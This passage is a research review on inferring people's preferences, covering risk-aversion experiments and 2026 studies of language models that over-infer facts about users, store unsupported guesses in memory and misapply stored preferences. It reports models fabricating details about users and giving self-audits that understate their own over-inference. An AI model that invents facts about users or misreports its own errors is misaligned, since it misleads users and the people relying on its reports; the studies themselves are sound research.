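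Armstrong (2021) explains in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* why further experiments may not settle such questions. A person might enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. We could test this by letting them choose the number they hear. If they enjoyed the match, they would choose a low number and get the same pleasure at a lower price. If they were biased, they might choose a number that cancelled the effect, or pick one at random. But unusual enough preferences could explain that behaviour too, as Armstrong's proof with Mindermann implies.

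Research on constructed preferences raises a more basic doubt. Its central idea is that people often form a preference only when asked for one, so the way of asking helps to create the answer. Suppose you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of another $1,000. Now suppose you instead receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Both problems offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. With problems of this form, Kahneman and Tversky found that most people chose the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second.

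In the noisy-signal model, people estimate each amount before combining them, so a single goal, making as much money as possible on average, can explain both choices. But if preferences are constructed, there may be no answer to which option these people really prefer. Oprea's experiments give some support to this view, since asking people to state a price instead of choosing from a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

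The best reply is that people recognise some of their own answers as mistakes. Someone who valued a mirror at $18 would presumably change their answer on learning that it paid $22.50. Oprea also cites two studies in which people agreed with basic principles of rational choice that they had violated when choosing between lotteries. If someone rejects an earlier answer for reasons they accept, we can call it an error without measuring a hidden preference.

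This works less well when people notice that their answers conflict but can't tell which one was wrong. Someone who learns that the two problems offer the same outcomes still has to decide whether to gamble. They may also change their mind just to please the experimenter. And some people see nothing wrong with their caution even after thinking about it.

People probably have settled preferences about some gambles and not others. Someone may have no settled view on whether to take $10 or an even chance of $22, but be quite sure that they would gamble if the prize were $100. A system that infers preferences could be wrong about the second choice, but there might be no preference for it to find in the first.

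### Tests that could separate taste from error

The table shows what the noisy-signal model predicts for four tests and what we should expect if caution is a stable taste. The "required prize" is the prize at which a person accepts the gamble half the time.

| Test | If caution comes from noisy signals | If caution is a stable taste |
|---|---|---|
| Distract or hurry the person | Required prize rises | Choices become more random, but the required prize stays the same |
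| Make the amounts easier to judge | Required prize falls toward the fair one | Required prize stays the same |
| Repeat the question without new information | Required prize stays the same | Required prize stays the same |
| Explain the likely results and ask again | Person wants the gamble and sees the refusal as a mistake | Person stands by the refusal |

In the example, if distraction raised ν from 0.2 to 0.3, the required prize would rise from $23.78 to $29.54. Khaw and colleagues cite several studies in which people became more cautious while holding letters or numbers in memory. But Olschewski and colleagues found that the memory task mainly made choices more random, with only a small and statistically insignificant increase in caution.

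Testing losses as well as gains would be more informative. If distraction makes the signals noisier, people should become more cautious about gains but more daring about losses. If the strain just makes them timid, they should become more cautious about both.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Oprea found that people who decided quickly showed more of the usual errors in both lotteries and mirrors. But they chose their own pace, so carelessness could explain both the speed and the errors. Randomly assigning people to deadlines would separate the effect of speed from differences between people.

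Repetition corrects the bias only if people can combine several signals before they decide. Four independent looks at the amounts would halve the noise and reduce the required prize to $20.89. Four separate choices, each based on one look, would all contain the full bias, so collecting more of them would not help the assistant. Experience with results, however, provides new information. Oprea cites studies in which caution about small stakes declined or disappeared with experience. This favours misperception as the explanation, although people may also get used to the suspense.

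The person's own reconsideration is the most direct evidence, but it needs careful interpretation. According to studies that Oprea cites, showing people the average payoff hardly changes how they value lotteries. That might suggest a real preference, but a misperception may also persist after people learn the average, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. An experimenter could therefore ask people which option they would want someone else to choose for them, as well as how attractive the gamble feels.

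For the 100 choices in the example, the assistant could explain that gambling every time has an 82 per cent chance of yielding more than $1,000 and ask what the person wants. It should ask about the number of gambles they will face, because someone can sensibly accept a hundred such gambles and refuse a single one. If the person understands the figures and still wants the $10 each time, the assistant has good reason to treat the caution as a preference.

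## User profiles inferred from three facts

Many assistants now store users' passing remarks and use them in later answers. A few remarks reveal very little about a person's life, so an assistant that tries to give personal answers often has to guess the rest. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures over-inference, which means asserting things about a user that the evidence does not support, with a benchmark called MirageBench.

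They gave twelve language models three facts about each of 150 invented people. One was a software engineer in Seattle who had just been rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a cup of coffee. For each person, the models wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a $100 birthday present, described the person's home and said what stressed them most. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge. It found 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four classes:

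- Grounded claims restate something the user said, such as that the engineer enjoys climbing.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. Someone who watched anime until four in the morning might be a night owl.
- Stereotyped claims rely on what people in the user's group are supposed to be like, for example that a software engineer has a modern, functional flat.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the facts, for example that the engineer is looking for a partner who shares a passion for adventure.

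Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference. A lucky guess counts too, because the classes depend on the evidence for a claim, not on whether it is true.

To check the judge, one person classified 400 of the claims, 100 from each class, without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on the exact class for 90 per cent of the claims, and on whether a claim went beyond the evidence for 95 per cent. On the second question, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 50 per cent agreement expected by chance, was 0.90. The person was stricter in 14 of the 20 disagreements on that question. Reweighting the sample to match the mix of claims in the whole study gives an over-inference rate of about 46 per cent by the person's labels, compared with 42 per cent by the judge's.

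Every model over-inferred, at rates ranging from 35 per cent of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Only about a quarter of the claims restated something the user had said. Claude Opus 4.6, which is closely related to the judge, had the second-lowest rate, and no judge from another company has yet checked the ranking.

### Tasks that invite invention

The rate depended heavily on the task. The table gives the percentage of claims in each class, rounded to the nearest whole number.

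| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotyped | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 15 | 27 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Letter of recommendation | 12 | 40 | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Main source of stress | 22 | 38 | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Weekend itinerary | 26 | 35 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| Dating profile | 34 | 38 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Birthday present | 40 | 33 | 9 | 18 | 27 |

(The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 59 per cent, but its detailed results give 57.8 per cent.) This pattern fits the prediction from perception research that errors grow as evidence weakens. An interest in climbing suggests a present, such as a chalk bag, but is almost no evidence about someone's furniture.

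However, the models always had three facts. Only the task varied, and the tasks differ in other ways. The prompt about the home asked for "what you think" it looks like, which is a request to guess. The prompt for the letter said to make it convincing, and all the prompts told the models to be specific. The judge also counted claims that a task takes for granted, for example that someone asking for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. Sun and colleagues accept that the rates for such tasks are upper bounds.

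Another of their results supports this objection. When they asked the models to list reasonable inferences from the same facts, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the claims incorrect. Changing the question removed most of the error, so much of the over-inference seems to arise when a model decides what to write rather than when it works out what the facts imply.

The objection doesn't excuse all of the invention, because more than a quarter of the claims went too far even when the user only wanted a present. An invented achievement in a letter of recommendation could also mislead an employer, even if the prompt encouraged it. A better test of the prediction would keep the task the same and vary the evidence. If weak evidence is the cause, five facts about someone's home should reduce invention in descriptions of that home, while five more facts about the cat should make little difference.

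### Filling in the blind spot

The visual system also fills in places where it has no evidence. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, because there are no light receptors there. People don't notice a hole, even with one eye closed, because the surrounding colour or pattern seems to continue across it. A line that crosses the blind spot looks unbroken. A model that describes an unknown home similarly produces a complete picture, which may not show which parts the model made up.

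But the visual system fills in the blind spot cautiously, by continuing what surrounds it. A small coin that falls entirely within the blind spot disappears, and people see the background in its place, not another object. The closest equivalent for an assistant is to extrapolate from a known fact, for example by assuming that a climber would rather visit a national park than a city. Claiming that the climber has mentored junior colleagues is more like seeing a new object in the blind spot.

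Fabricated claims made up 31 per cent of the total and stereotyped ones only 11 per cent. If the models filled gaps with a prior based on population statistics, we might expect mostly stereotypes, so these figures are some evidence against such a prior. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the judge labelled a claim fabricated if it had no basis in the facts and no link to a recognisable group. The models' typical inventions included warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants, which are common in all sorts of homes, and an observer who knew only what most homes are like might guess the same. The judge and the annotator also disagreed most often about whether a claim was stereotyped or fabricated. Comparing the fabricated claims with surveys of how people live would show how many are reasonable guesses about people in general.

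The letters suggest a different kind of prior, one about texts rather than people. Most letters of recommendation praise leadership, so a model that has learned what such letters usually contain will credit any user with leadership. This would explain why the letters contained five times as many fabricated claims as stereotyped ones.

Stereotypes still had some influence. A third of the invented people fitted common stereotypes and another third defied them, like the kindergarten teacher who could lift 500 pounds. The over-inference rate was 45 per cent for the first group and 37 per cent for the second, and it was higher for the first group in all twelve models. About two-thirds of the gap came from stereotyped claims. The models saw only the three facts, so a surprising fact must have led them to make fewer of the usual guesses, as evidence should when it conflicts with a prior.

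### Models' audits of their own inferences

After each task, the models sorted the claims in their own responses into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference, 13 per cent, but the judge found the most in its responses, 49 per cent. Kimi K2.5 reported 58 per cent, and the judge found 43 per cent. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge.

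This result is uncertain, and Sun and colleagues call it exploratory. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. The result also depends heavily on the two most lenient auditors, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o Mini, without which the correlation weakens to −0.33. The most likely explanation is that models apply different standards for what counts as a reasonable inference. A low self-reported rate may therefore only reflect a lenient standard, and developers shouldn't use these reports to choose the safer model.

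An audit is more useful for comparing one model's own responses. When one response had more over-inference than is typical for the model and the other had less, Qwen3-8B's audit ranked the two correctly 58 per cent of the time and Qwen3.6 Plus's did so 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But over-inference varied so much between tasks that an audit could do well just by marking down every description of a home. Comparing responses to the same task would rule this out. The study also didn't test whether revising answers after the audit would improve them.

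### Guesses that stay in memory

In a small pilot, the twelve models kept a written profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 19 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4 and 5 per cent of their entries per round. Two small models replaced most of their entries each round.

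The pilot used only two invented people. Its instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some accumulation was inevitable. But the models could remove contradicted guesses, and Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model removed a guess because it had been contradicted. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile of someone who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

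In perception, error should shrink as relevant evidence accumulates. We can't tell from the pilot whether this happened, because nobody checked what share of the stored attributes was wrong. Storing guesses can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a model starts from even odds, comes to think there is a 60 per cent chance that a user is single, and writes "single" in the profile. If it then treats that note as new, independent evidence in each of the next seven rounds, its confidence will rise to 96 per cent, although the user has said nothing more on the subject. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each entry as stated by the user or guessed by the model, which would help prevent this.

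### True preferences in the wrong situation

An assistant can also go wrong with a preference that the user really has. The benchmark in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) has 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in each pair share a stored preference and a request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation they can afford hand-poured coffee, and in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from an urn.

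Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, applied the preference in both situations for 71 to 92 per cent of pairs and gave two appropriate answers for only 4 to 18 per cent. These figures exclude pairs in which the model hedged between two options, which may sometimes have been sensible. Most models did much better when they could choose from four prepared replies. For example, Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

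Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, treat the problem as Bayesian inference. For a request q, stored memories m and a possible intention i,

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The stored preference affects the prior, and the wording of the request is the evidence. Suppose a user usually likes music with a strong beat, so the prior probability that they want it now is 0.7. The user asks for something to help them sleep. If people who want a strong beat ask this way 5 per cent of the time, and people who want something calm ask this way 50 per cent of the time, the probability that this user wants a strong beat falls to 0.19. An assistant that recommends dance music has given the prior too much weight.

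In tests by Feng and colleagues, people correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86 per cent of the time, while four older models did so 6 to 38 per cent of the time. The researchers then had models imagine how a user would word each possible intention and compare the result with the actual request. When several preferences were involved, this raised the share of cases that the models handled correctly from about 40 to 52 per cent. The improvement suggests that the models had been neglecting evidence in the wording, but most of the gap between them and people remained.

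Training could make the problem worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. When the prompt told the model to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the personalised answer 43 per cent of the time and the one without memories 41 per cent. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 35 and 49 per cent.

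Where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalised answer 45 per cent of the time. A Skywork reward model given the memories scored that answer higher 81 per cent of the time. A policy trained against that reward model would probably learn to use memories more often than these users wanted. The study selected questions for which memories made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

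### How users react to inferences about them

People don't necessarily mind being profiled. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. The users rated 77 per cent of the inferences as accurate and were mostly curious about them. They rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

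Participants disliked 22 inferences that misrepresented them and 15 accurate ones that exposed something they wanted to keep private. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of only 1.7. One participant objected that ChatGPT treated something mentioned once as a "large core memory". Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the company that runs the assistant doing so.

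The high accuracy rating doesn't contradict the MirageBench results. The rated inferences came from long histories instead of three facts, and users judged whether they were true, not whether the evidence supported them. The study also had few participants, and they were unusually familiar with AI.

### Asking, withholding and marking guesses

An assistant can check a guess about a user by asking a question, much as people can often check what lies in their blind spot by moving their eyes. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), people chose between possible replies in 500 conversations. When a stored preference had become doubtful, such as when a lover of savoury food began exploring bakeries, 82 per cent of their choices were replies that asked a question, checked the preference or offered alternatives, and 9 per cent were replies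 that simply acted on it. But eight models mainly acted on the doubtful preference in 59 per cent of their own replies.

Telling the models when to ask tended to make them more cautious even about settled preferences, so it didn't solve the problem. Training worked better. Dey and colleagues rewarded four open models when their replies, and the strategy that could be read from their internal activity, matched people's choices. The share of replies with a suitable strategy rose from 48 to about 66 per cent. This is good evidence that models can learn when to ask, but the study didn't measure how many unsupported claims remained.

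Asking users questions may prevent one error, but it can also make them less careful about catching others. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people, some of whom answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made a recommendation. They were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time checking the recommendation and accepted more recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about.

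Withholding information has a clearer drawback. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests where memories from one part of a user's life could intrude on another. Supplying only memories that closely resembled the request cut intrusions from 56 to 24 per cent of cases, but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 23 to 71 per cent. Grouping the memories under headings such as health and finance reduced intrusions by only about 9 percentage points, but without losing useful memories.

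There is less evidence about marking guesses as guesses. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants could see the messages behind each inference and used them to decide what to correct or restrict. Both findings suggest that marking guesses helps people catch errors, but not that it reduces the number of errors models make. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, which could make a model less likely to mark its guesses.

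MirageBench would give models little credit for labelling their guesses. One of its examples of a stereotyped claim says that a software engineer's flat "probably" has a modern design, so a guess can count as over-inference even when the model labels it as one. A fairer test would repeat the six tasks but let models ask one question, leave a detail out or label it as a guess, and would count labelled guesses separately. Researchers could then check whether details that a model calls 60 per cent likely are right about 60 per cent of the time.
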